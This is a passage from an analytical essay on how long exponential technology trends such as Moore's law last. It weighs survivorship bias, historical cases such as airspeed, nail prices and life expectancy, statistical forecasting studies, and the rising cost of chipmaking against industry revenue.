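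| How the hazard changes with age | Chance of ending within ten years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 14% | 61 years |
| Proportional to age | 26% | 25 years |
| Proportional to age squared | 37% | 16 years |
| Doubles every ten years | 50% | 10 years |

If the hazard doubles every decade, a trend has roughly ten years left whether it is 40 or 61 years old, so its long past gives almost no evidence that it will continue. Nobody has shown which row describes chips. The choice of row changes the answer more than the length of the record does. For example, counting from 1975 instead of 1965 raises the first row's figure only from 14% to 16%.

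Readers replying to Alexander raised a version of this problem. One wanted evidence that the lifetimes of exponential trends follow the distribution the rule needs. Another said deciding whether the rule applies means deciding whether the trend has a built-in limit, which was the original question. Alexander's defenders answered that he offers the rule only for people with no other information, so anyone who prefers a different number should say what information it comes from.

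That is a fair demand to make of someone who says only that every exponential flattens, since the slogan gives no date. Alexander goes further and says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level bears the burden of proof, and must either give a model of the process or explain why they don't use the Lindy rule. But a critic can meet the second demand without a full model, by giving a reason to think that the hazard is rising.

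### Which trends we notice

Long-lasting trends are also easier to find. Suppose every trend lasts either 10 or 60 years, and both kinds start at the same steady rate. At any given moment, six times as many of the long ones are running. A survey of trends in progress would therefore find that about 86% are the long kind, although they make up only half of all the trends that start. This is the weighting by duration in Caves's analysis.

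The survey's 86% figure is a good guide to a trend picked at random from those in progress, but a trend that has just begun has only a 50% chance of being one of the long ones. An optimist who uses Moore's law and other famous survivors to predict the future of a young technology is mistakenly using the 86% figure instead of the 50% figure.

Fame can also bias the sample in the other direction. One person replying to Alexander noted that most people hear about a fad when it is near its peak, so someone who has just heard of one is probably seeing it late in its life.

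Researchers who study extinction risk face an extreme form of this problem. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas quotes an argument that if humans could evolve only after ten million years without an asteroid impact, they will find such a period when they look back, whatever the true rate of impacts. Thomas thinks these effects are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. They should matter less for technologies anyway, because people survive the end of a technological trend and can count the trends that stopped.

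### A rule that is almost always right

Someone who says every year that a trend won't end this year will be right 59 times out of 60 if the trend lasts sixty years. Alexander described rules like this in a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. His first example is a security guard who hears noises at night and always decides they are just the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

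The guard's judgment carries no information because he would make the same one if there were a robber. A warning or a reassurance is informative only if people give it more often when it is true than when it is false. Hutcheson's 38:0 may have the same weakness. If it counts forecasts that Moore's law would continue, someone who always predicted continuation could have achieved the same score. His arguments about investment and invention are better evidence than the score, since people can check them separately.

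Another of Alexander's stories shows how such rules can take over a profession. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of a queen's experts study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, while others always say the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes the first group and promotes the second, and after five hundred years only the second is left. Hutcheson's advice on how to answer colleagues who call Moore's law dead could have a similar effect on chip engineers.

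The story also shows why agreement among such experts adds little evidence. If the queen thinks an eruption is unlikely and ten advisers agree, she may become much more confident, even though all ten are repeating the rule she already had. Similarly, ten executives who each say that past walls fell are all making the same argument.

Alexander's own Lindy argument is better than the guard's rule, because it gives a probability that depends on the trend's age and on how far ahead one looks. But at any one time it gives the same probability to every prediction with the same deadline, whether it comes from a crank or an engineer with measurements.

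### What separates one prediction from another

In Gott's example of Bill Clinton's presidency, knowing the rule that would end it helped the prediction far more than knowing how long Clinton had served. Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days when Gott published his formula, which predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. A comparison with the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295. When Gott added the date on which presidents leave office, the two-term limit and the chances of re-election, death and removal, the range became 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795.

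A stated mechanism can also raise the probability of a predicted end. In 2004 the Lindy odds that clock speeds would stop rising within two years were 2 to 25. Engineers then knew that voltage had stopped falling and that nothing was ready to replace CMOS. Suppose these conditions were ten times as likely shortly before a stop as at other times. The odds would rise to 20 to 25, a 44% chance. The factor of ten is illustrative and open to dispute. For a warning that someone issues every year regardless of conditions, the factor is one and the chance stays at 7%.

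One way to estimate the factor is to check when the same argument would have predicted a wall in the past. The argument that chips are becoming too hard to make would have done so in every decade, so its long run of failures counts against it. The argument that chips are becoming too hot would have done so in the late 1970s as well as in 2001. Adding the condition that no cooler type of circuit is available leaves only 2001, because engineers already had CMOS in the 1970s. The failures of cruder arguments are not evidence against this narrower argument, because it would not have led to those predictions.

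Quantities matter in a forecast because they let other people check the argument before the predicted date. For example, engineers could check Moore's 1975 estimate of how much more growth clever design could supply. Quantities also help show which part of a forecast failed. Moore's estimate was too low in the long run, although growth did slow as he predicted.

A prediction can include a mechanism and a quantity and still be wrong. Moore's 1993 warning about the gate oxide had both, and engineers got past the limit he described. But the warning identified what had to change, so anyone who disagreed could look for a way to change it.

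## Technologies that stopped improving

To find out how often predicted walls fall, we also have to count the technologies that stopped improving. Trends outside chipmaking have ended for several reasons, and only some of those reasons look like walls.

### Airspeed

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling about every 11 years. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the 1976 record, which still stands for crewed jets. At the old pace the record would have passed the speed of a satellite in low orbit by about 2010, so the trend had to end. But no one in 1960 could have used that argument to work out whether the trend had fifteen or fifty years left.

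Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten treats the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limit and then replaced it. The last was the ramjet, which uses its own forward speed to compress the air it burns, and Alexander puts its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about DNA data, similarly describes each long trend in computing as a combination of several S-shaped curves, one for each technology that eventually levels off.

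On this view, a trend ends when nobody develops the next technology, sometimes for financial reasons. Faster flight was already possible in 1976, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had passed 7,200 km/h in 1967.

The cruising speed of passenger aircraft levelled off even earlier. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at around 900 km/h, and so does the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel per passenger. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but most travellers would not pay to fly that fast, and the airlines that flew it retired it without a replacement.

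### The price of nails

Nails have barely changed in three centuries, so their price is unusually easy to follow. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, found that nail prices fell about tenfold relative to other consumer prices between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century. From 1792 to 1930 the decline averaged 1.6% a year. Nails accounted for 0.4% of the American economy in 1810, slightly more than household computer purchases do today, but less than 0.01% by 2017.

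This trend also spanned several successive technologies. A blacksmith needed about a minute to forge one nail. Machines that cut nails from strips of iron spread after the 1780s, and wire nails took over around 1890. A worker tending seven modern machines makes about 3,500 nails a minute.

The price of nails fell quickly from the early 1820s to 1860, was roughly flat for two decades, and then fell quickly again until about 1930. Someone who predicted in 1880 that nails would get no cheaper would have been wrong, despite twenty years of supporting data. The same prediction in 1930 would have been right, at least for American nails, whose real price has risen since.

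Sichel traces the rise in nail prices mainly to higher steel prices and a fall in measured productivity (output relative to all inputs). He finds the fall puzzling, because manufacturers are unlikely to have forgotten how to organise a factory. Part of the explanation may be that the price series stopped tracking the same product. Imports had taken about 70% of the market by the 1980s, and American firms moved into specialised, more expensive nails.

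Import prices suggest that ordinary nails may have kept getting cheaper. These prices fell nearly 60% in real terms from 1974 to 2018, or about 2% a year, which is as fast as in the earlier years of rapid decline. But the import series at first covered nails, screws and bolts and later covered all fabricated metal products, and cheap foreign labour could account for some of the fall.

Sichel estimates that buying a nail and driving it in costs 7.7 cents with a hammer and 3.6 cents with a nail gun. Measured by the cost of a fastened joint, progress has therefore been greater than the price of nails suggests.

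If anyone predicted that nails would stop getting cheaper, the prediction is not famous, so a collection of well-known warnings would leave out this case however we scored it.

### Bubble memory

Bubble memory stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film and kept it when the power was off. Engineers at Bell Labs developed it in the late 1960s, and in the 1970s many people expected it to replace disk drives. In 1979 Intel announced a bubble chip that held one megabit, 16 times as much as the largest ordinary memory chips then reaching the market. Texas Instruments left the business in 1981, and most other makers followed during the 1980s. By the mid-1980s ordinary memory chips could hold a megabit too, and disk drives kept getting cheaper.

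Bubble memory stopped improving before it reached a physical limit. It could probably have become denser for years, but its rivals improved faster and customers had no reason to wait for it. Its doubters were right within a few years, so a long run of failed warnings never built up.

One way to catch such cases is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* does this with technologies that MIT's Technology Review named as coming breakthroughs, and rates the magazine's forecasts as poor. A reference class of technologies that experts once found promising would therefore look much worse than one of technologies that became household names.

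### Life expectancy

The closest parallel to the argument from Moore's law comes from demography. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly and wrongly declared that a ceiling was close. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, updated their chart and reports that life expectancy passed the proposed ceilings, on average, within five years of their publication.

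Some failed predictions of a limit to life expectancy were careless. In 1928 a demographer named Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy below 65, when women in New Zealand had already passed it. Other predictions were based on a mechanism and a calculation. In *In search of Methuselah*, Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990) calculated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at every age for life expectancy to reach 85. That is most of the 75% cut in overall mortality they expected from curing the major degenerative diseases, so they thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would exceed 85. Japanese women had reached that figure by 2004, though the forecast held up for longer for men and women combined.

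In 2004 Vaupel told a reporter for *In Methuselah's Mould* that the highest life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years a decade, "maybe a little faster", and could reach 100 within six decades. Discover's *Staying Alive* extends the trend to 122.5 years in 2150.

Vaupel and Oeppen also proposed a test in *The linear rise in the number of our days* (2019). They reasoned that if life expectancy were near a ceiling, gains in the longest-lived population should be slowing.

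Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries, whereas most published figures combine the death rates of all ages in a single calendar year. Life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Using six forecasting methods, they estimated that the gain for people born between 1939 and 2000 was 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a reduction of 37 to 52%. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no birth year up to 2000 reaches that average.

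Lifespan forecasts like these have been too low before, so the team tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans they could largely observe. Depending on the method, the errors were between 13% and 79% of the gap between the old trend and the new forecasts. Similar underestimates could explain part of the predicted slowdown, but probably not all of it.

The strongest evidence is where the earlier gains came from. In Switzerland, over half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five and 70% from deaths before age twenty, and the data for those ages are observed. Child mortality has fallen so far that little is left to gain from reducing it. Moore made the same kind of argument in 1975, that little was left to gain from reducing wasted space on memory chips.

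Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, found more encouraging results in 450 regions of Western Europe. Average yearly gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 by 2018–2019 for men, and from about 72 to 35 for women. Most of the slowdown was in regions where people already died younger. In the longest-lived tenth of regions, men gained 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s. The researchers conclude that longer lives remain possible.

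Their figures for women are less encouraging. In the leading tenth of regions, women's annual gains in life expectancy fell by about a quarter, from 60 days to 44. Even the regional record for women rose by an average of 49 days a year between 1992 and 2019, roughly half the three months that Oeppen and Vaupel described. The comparison is rough, since Japan held the world record for much of that time, but it is hard to reconcile with an unbroken line.

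People who predicted a specific maximum for life expectancy have mostly been wrong, but those who now report slower gains have good evidence. Counting both as predictions of a limit would hide this difference, as it does for transistor density.

### When experts were too cautious

Solar power is one of several cases that support the optimists. Alexander reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that shows successive solar power projections from the "WEO". He takes this to be an organisation, but it is the World Energy Outlook, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition projected that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, so they were not pure forecasts. Still, anyone who planned around them would have built too little.

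Alexander gives the United Nations' birth-rate projections as a similar case. In country after country, the UN projected that the decline was about to level off, but birth rates kept falling. Forecasters make this error with unwelcome trends too, since few of these governments wanted birth rates to fall. They seem to find it hard to predict a number far from any they have seen.

Solar panels also became cheaper than expected. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared energy experts' forecasts of what various technologies would cost in 2019 with extrapolations from past data. The extrapolations were more accurate, but both methods usually overestimated costs.

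Experts can also overestimate progress. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Solar and nuclear forecasters both had detailed knowledge of their technologies. Assuming that experts underestimate progress would have improved the solar forecasts but made the nuclear ones worse.

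The most direct evidence about walls comes from Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drive components, such as the heads that read and write data. Engineers at some firms concluded that heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, were near their limit, and their firms switched to a newer kind. Engineers at other firms kept improving ferrite heads and reached recording densities well beyond the supposed limit.

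The engineers Christensen describes were specialists who wrongly wrote off ferrite heads, a component they understood well, so their mistake deserves more weight than a columnist's. A plateau at one company may only show that the company has stopped trying to improve the technology. The example is also narrow, because it concerns an old component that lasted longer than expected. Firms that switched early kept raising density too, so the industry's trend did not depend on who was right about ferrite.

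### Studies of many technologies at once

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so researchers have also tested forecasts on many technologies together. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted a formula to the earlier data and compared its forecast with what happened next.

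They tested several formulas, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly everything in the database grew exponentially, so doublings came at regular intervals. In later work, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them only weakly confirms a forecast.

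Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grow more than proportionally with how far ahead one looks. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 2.5% a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

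Farmer and Lafond used largely the same database and a simpler method. They averaged a technology's last five yearly changes in cost and assumed that the average would continue. If each year's change is the true trend plus random noise, the expected squared error, measured in units of one year's squared noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the average. The τ term comes from random shocks that pile up over time. The τ²/m term comes from having estimated the trend from a short record, and it dominates at long horizons. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times one year's noise after one year, 8 times after ten years and 14 times after twenty.

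Real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After a correction for this, the formula matched the errors in over 6,000 test forecasts. For solar modules, with 33 years of data, it implies that ten-year forecasts are typically off by about a factor of two in either direction, with only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

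Farmer and Lafond's study is the best general evidence that improving trends tend to continue. They find that trends sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the shortfall is statistically detectable only beyond 11 years, where they have much less data.

### How the researchers chose the technologies

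Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. This requirement favors products that sell, because people mostly publish such records for them. Bubble memory, for example, was on the market for hardly ten years. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much for any technology in their database, so it contains few dying products.

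Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, also chosen for availability, and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. These included nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising, as well as crude oil, American corn and gas pipelines. The filter makes sense for their question, which was how well one can forecast improving technologies. But they applied the test to each technology's whole record, including the years their forecasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for a decade and then reversed was therefore more likely to fail the test and be dropped.

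| Sample | Share with a clear improving trend |
|---|---|
| 53 technologies kept | 100%, by construction |
| 66 technologies with usable data | 80% |
| All technologies that anyone tried to develop | Unknown, probably much lower |

The study's 80% is the figure to cite as evidence that technologies keep improving, though even that excludes technologies too short-lived to produce a record. But a technology can also miss the threshold because its record is short and noisy, and some of the 13 were commodities whose prices depend on scarcity. Farmer and Lafond report that removing data in various ways did not change their basic results.

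The sample is also narrow for its size. By the study's own labels, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Only four are computer hardware or electronic components. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so the study cannot show whether those chemicals kept getting cheaper through the oil shocks that began the following year.

Neither study recorded whether anyone had predicted a wall. A technology that improved for thirty years would look the same in the database whether people had predicted a wall every year or never. The results show how often trends continue, which is related to but different from how often predicted walls fall.

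### Whether a base rate exists

There seems to be no usable base rate for how often predicted walls fall, and missing data is only part of the problem. In the airspeed example, designers got past the limits of three generations of engine but not the fourth, so 75% of the walls fell and the trend still ended. Every trend that ends at a wall follows this pattern, with some number of walls that fell and one that held. A high share of fallen walls is therefore compatible with every trend eventually stopping.

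The answer also depends on what we count as a wall holding. No physical obstacle stopped bubble memory, and cost stopped airliners from improving. Ferrite heads improved past their predicted limit, but disk-drive makers eventually abandoned them. For nails, it is unclear whether progress stopped at all. Strict and loose definitions could give very different rates for the same cases.

Most of the known biases make walls look weaker than they are. Famous trends are the ones that survived, databases favour products that sold for a long time, and studies of improvement leave out technologies that did not improve. Other biases make walls look stronger than they are. Engineers solve many problems before outsiders hear of them, so a list of public warnings omits problems that were easily solved. Some trends ended for lack of buyers, when nobody was trying hard to get past the limits.

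These opposing biases are probably smaller, at least for the cases people usually cite. The true share of walls that fall is therefore likely lower than the share among familiar examples, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

The statistical studies support the more modest claim that, if a technology's cost has been falling steadily, extending the trend for ten years gives a reasonable first forecast, provided the error bars are wide and the forecast allows for slightly slower progress further out. But the method uses only past costs, so it would give the same forecast whether or not engineers had found a specific obstacle ahead, and anyone who has found one still has to argue separately about whether it will slow progress.

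## The rising cost of getting past each wall

The third premise is that engineers can overcome new walls as they overcame earlier ones, at a price someone will pay. Chipmakers got past most of their walls, but the price kept rising. If it keeps rising faster than the income that pays for it, chip density could stop improving even though engineers still know how to improve it.

### How many researchers Moore's law needs

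Four economists made the best-known estimate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, which doubles it about every two years. The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so by this accounting research productivity fell 18-fold. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep transistor counts doubling every two years.

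The estimate of the number of researchers divides the combined research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if companies spent much of it on machines. The estimate therefore measures spending rather than headcount, which suits a question about price.

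Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of the spending to count. Their answer depends a good deal on that choice.

| Spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each company's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| All spending by chip companies, with conglomerates and some newer firms at reduced weight | 26-fold |
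| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold |

The figure for Intel mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. That makes the figure a poor measure of difficulty.

All these estimates are conservative because they assume steady growth. If density was doubling only every 2.9 years by the end of the period, as Intel's figures suggest, the lowest estimate of the fall in research productivity rises from 8-fold to about 12-fold.

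### Objections to the estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to Bloom et al.'s definition of an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

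This is a good objection to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. But it doesn't affect the third premise, because Moore's law is an exponential trend and the premise is about the cost of sustaining it.

Guzey and colleagues also show how four adjustments could wipe out the 18-fold rise:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors cuts it to 8-fold, as in the economists' own table.
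- Semiconductors now have many uses besides processors, such as solar cells and sensors. If that halves the share of research relevant to density, the rise is 4-fold.
- Talented engineers may have left for software companies. If the average chip researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
- Older and more bureaucratic companies may get half as much out of each researcher, which would turn the rise into a fall.

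They say the true number is extremely unlikely to have stayed constant, and offer the exercise only to show how fragile the estimate is. Bloom and colleagues replied that a critic would have to believe that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy explain why chipmakers spent more, but they don't reduce the amount spent. A company that needs four ordinary engineers to replace one brilliant engineer who left for Google still has to pay four salaries. Only the first two adjustments lower the cost of keeping up the trend, and they leave it at about four times its 1971 level.

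*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, raises a more basic objection. The calculation assumes that extra researchers produce extra progress, but the data don't test this. Companies might have hired more people simply because sales were growing, and the new hires might have achieved little. In that case the data would look the same, but the trend might have continued with far fewer researchers. Anyone who accepts the estimate therefore needs an independent reason to think the spending was necessary.

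It is hard to believe that most of the increase in research spending was waste, because companies that stopped spending did not stay at the leading edge, and companies competing on price have an incentive to cut research that achieves nothing. These reasons don't show exactly how much was wasted.

The blog Nintil instead counted only TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment, since these companies work on fitting more transistors onto chips, not on designing them. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after dividing by wages. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so part of the increase is one firm's growth, as with Intel. Research effort was not constant under any selection Nintil tried.

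### Factories and machines

After paying for the research behind a new process, a company still has to build a factory for it. In 1996 Intel was spending $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion on its two new plants. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite an industry estimate of $7 billion for a plant in 2017. They say that designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production cost roughly as much again.

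Hutcheson says the industry spends ten times what it did in 1996, which implies a cost of $11 billion to $13 billion at about the same date. Plants differ in size, which may explain the gap. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, puts the cost of advanced factories at $10 billion to $20 billion, and uses the name Rock's law for the exponential rise in the cost of making denser chips.

Bajarin avoids the problem of size by estimating the capital needed to process a fixed number of wafers, 50,000 a month.

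| Date | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | One Intel plant | $1.1–1.3 billion |
| 2017 | One leading-edge plant, industry estimate | $7 billion |
| About 2017 | One leading-edge plant, from Hutcheson's "10X" | $11–13 billion |
| About 2020 | 50,000 wafers a month at N5 | About $16 billion |
| 2026 | 50,000 wafers a month at N2 or A16 | $28–30 billion |

The cost rose about 24-fold over the 30 years in this table, or 11% a year. The comparison is rough, but the rate matches the one that The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports from Thompson and Spanuth for the previous 25 years. General inflation accounts for some of the increase, since American consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period.

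Bajarin attributes much of the recent jump in cost to equipment that companies can no longer reuse. At the last major transition, they reused 60 to 70% of their machines. The newest nodes use a differently shaped transistor and put the power wiring on the back of the wafer, which makes much of the old equipment obsolete.

Customers have paid for the increase in capital cost so far, as wafer prices have risen about as fast. A production line running at full capacity for five years processes three million wafers, so the capital comes to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,700 at N2. Both figures are about a third of the rumoured wafer prices, $16,000 at N5 and $30,000 at N2.

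The most expensive single machines print the circuit patterns. According to *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned website, the first extreme ultraviolet machines cost about $180 million each when they entered production in 2018 and 2019. Their successors, High-NA machines, print finer lines and cost about $380 million. ICLE puts the price of the newer machines above $400 million.

These prices have risen more slowly than Moore feared. His figures of $12,000 for a piece of equipment in 1968 and $12 million by the mid-1990s imply growth of about 29% a year. At that pace, a machine would now cost more than $20 billion. Instead, prices have risen from $12 million to $400 million in 30 years, or about 12% a year, even when an ordinary tool of the 1990s is compared with the most expensive one on sale today.

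High-NA machines can already print finer lines, but chipmakers can also decline to buy them until they are worth the price. TSMC is the largest customer for such machines, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company would adopt them only once they were mature and cost-effective, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026).

### Companies that stopped paying

Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies that made cutting-edge chips around 2000. By 2018, all but three had stopped making the investments needed to stay at the cutting edge. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* counts four remaining companies, including Intel and Samsung.

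Hutcheson's statement that there is still no economic barrier is true of the industry as a whole, but about 22 of 25 companies reached a price they would not or could not pay. Judging whether leading-edge chipmaking is affordable from TSMC's profits is the mistake Wald warned against, because those profits leave out the companies that could not afford to continue.

High fixed costs make this kind of concentration likely. A company has to pay for research, masks and factories before it sells any chips, so it needs very large sales to spread those costs over. Thompson and Spanuth report that in 2014 Intel's fixed costs exceeded its variable costs for the first time since computers spread through the economy in the 1990s.

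Concentration also helped pay for the trend. If the same total sales go to three companies instead of 25, each has on average about eight times as much money to invest. But the industry can't repeat that gain, because going from three companies to one would only triple the survivor's sales. A new entrant such as Rapidus would divide the market again.

### Warnings that lead people to act

A warning can be correct and still not come true because people act on it. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will fall within ten years, and the town spends heavily on repairs. If the bridge stands, that doesn't show that the engineer was wrong or that bridges don't need repairs.

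Each new generation of chip technology needs new lenses, chemicals, wafers and measuring tools, all made by different companies. A supplier that is ready three years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is late holds up everyone else. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a shared schedule, or roadmap, to coordinate suppliers. The problems marked in red on the roadmap were in effect predicted walls with dates attached, and companies published them so that someone would solve them.

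According to Flamm, this coordination apparently raised the pace of innovation for more than a decade. SemiAnalysis, in a post sponsored by a maker of measuring equipment, says a predictable schedule also helped companies raise money for factories and let managers hire and plan investments with less risk.

A list of red problems that never stopped the industry is therefore evidence that a large, organised effort overcame the obstacles, but it doesn't show how hard they would have been to overcome without one. Suppose engineers get past 90% of walls when the industry fully funds the work and 20% when it doesn't. If every past wall received full funding, the record will show a 90% success rate. If the next wall has only a 50% chance of full funding, engineers have a 55% chance of getting past it. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody could see the gap between 90% and 55% from a list of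 failed predictions.

The end of the roadmap gives a weak test of whether coordination helped sustain the pace. Flamm reports that Intel and others apparently withdrew around 2012, when the last, incomplete official edition came out, and that the two-year cycle ended with the 14 nm node in 2014. Less coordination may have slowed the pace. But the slowdown could also have weakened coordination, since companies have less reason to follow a shared schedule they can't keep. With so few companies left at the leading edge, there was also less to coordinate.

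Effort did not always work, either. The larger wafers planned for the 22 nm node never arrived. Gelsinger's warning about heat drew plenty of attention and money, but clock speeds still stopped rising. Such failures are the clearest evidence about the obstacles themselves, because people tried hard to get past them.

Optimists can best use this point to argue that warnings help walls fall. Hutcheson's advice to challenge colleagues who call Moore's law dead then looks risky, because discouraging warnings may also discourage the effort they prompt. The same point means that doubters should say who would have to pay to prove their predictions wrong.

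### Revenue grew too

Rising costs are not a problem if income rises with them. Hutcheson's case rests on demand, and Chip History quotes his comment on the 1996 article that "the demand for more Moore is unlimited". Nintil similarly argues that rising research budgets may be normal, since many things in a growing economy increase exponentially, and that they become worrying only if they take up a large share of GDP.

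Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for better chips. The cycle can also run in reverse, with higher costs slowing improvement, slower improvement reducing sales growth, and weaker sales making the next investment less attractive. In 2018 they thought this reversal had begun for general-purpose processors, and that customers switching to specialised chips would take away the revenue that had funded improvements.

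Thompson and Spanuth were right that buyers would switch to specialised chips. But the largest group of those chips, the ones for AI, used the newest nodes, so the money still reached the companies that develop those nodes. On Bajarin's account, AI demand now pays for nodes that no longer make transistors cheaper. In July 2026 TSMC raised the top of its planned capital spending for the year from $56 billion to $64 billion because of AI demand, according to Kwon's *TSMC "AI 수요 갈수록 강해져"…올해 투자 95조원으로 늘려* (2026). By comparison, Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories over the decade before Thompson and Spanuth's paper.

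TSMC is the company best able to bear these costs, and they still take a large share of its sales. In the second quarter of 2026 its operating margin was 60.3%, 7.4 points below its gross margin. Research, marketing and administration together made up that difference, so research alone took less than 7.4% of sales. Capital spending is much larger. TSMC forecast third-quarter sales of about $45 billion, an annual pace of $180 billion, and its $64 billion of capital spending is a little over a third of that.

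Even that third overstates what TSMC pays to get past new obstacles, because part of it goes to extra capacity for existing technology, which pays for itself through higher sales. NOWnews reports that the company has nearly 20 plants under way, including extra capacity for its existing 3 nm node. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% and left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), so planned spending became a slightly smaller share of expected sales.

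### When spending would reach a ceiling

No industry can spend more than it earns indefinitely, so a bill that grows faster than revenue must eventually hit a limit. Suppose the industry now spends a share s of its revenue on reaching the next node and could spend at most a share c. If spending grows at a rate g and revenue at a lower rate r, the ceiling arrives after

t = ln(c/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r)) years

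Take spending of 10% of revenue, a ceiling of 40%, spending growth of 12% a year and revenue growth of 6%. The share has to quadruple, and it rises by about 5.7% a year (1.12/1.06), which takes 25 years. All four inputs are illustrative. The 12% is close to the measured growth in factory costs, but the others are round numbers. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Years until the ceiling |
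|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Ceiling of 50% instead of 40% | 29 |
| Spending starts at 20% of revenue | 13 |
| Revenue grows 9% a year | 51 |
| Revenue grows 12% a year | Never |

The time available depends most on the gap between the two growth rates. Being willing to spend 50% of revenue instead of 40% adds only four years, while raising revenue growth by three percentage points doubles the time available.

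Once spending reached the ceiling, progress would slow but not stop, because spending could still grow as fast as revenue. In Nintil's model, each percentage gain in density takes more effort than the last, and the rate of improvement eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of effort. If that growth rate fell from 12% to 6%, density that had doubled every three years would eventually double every six. Rising wages would slow progress further.

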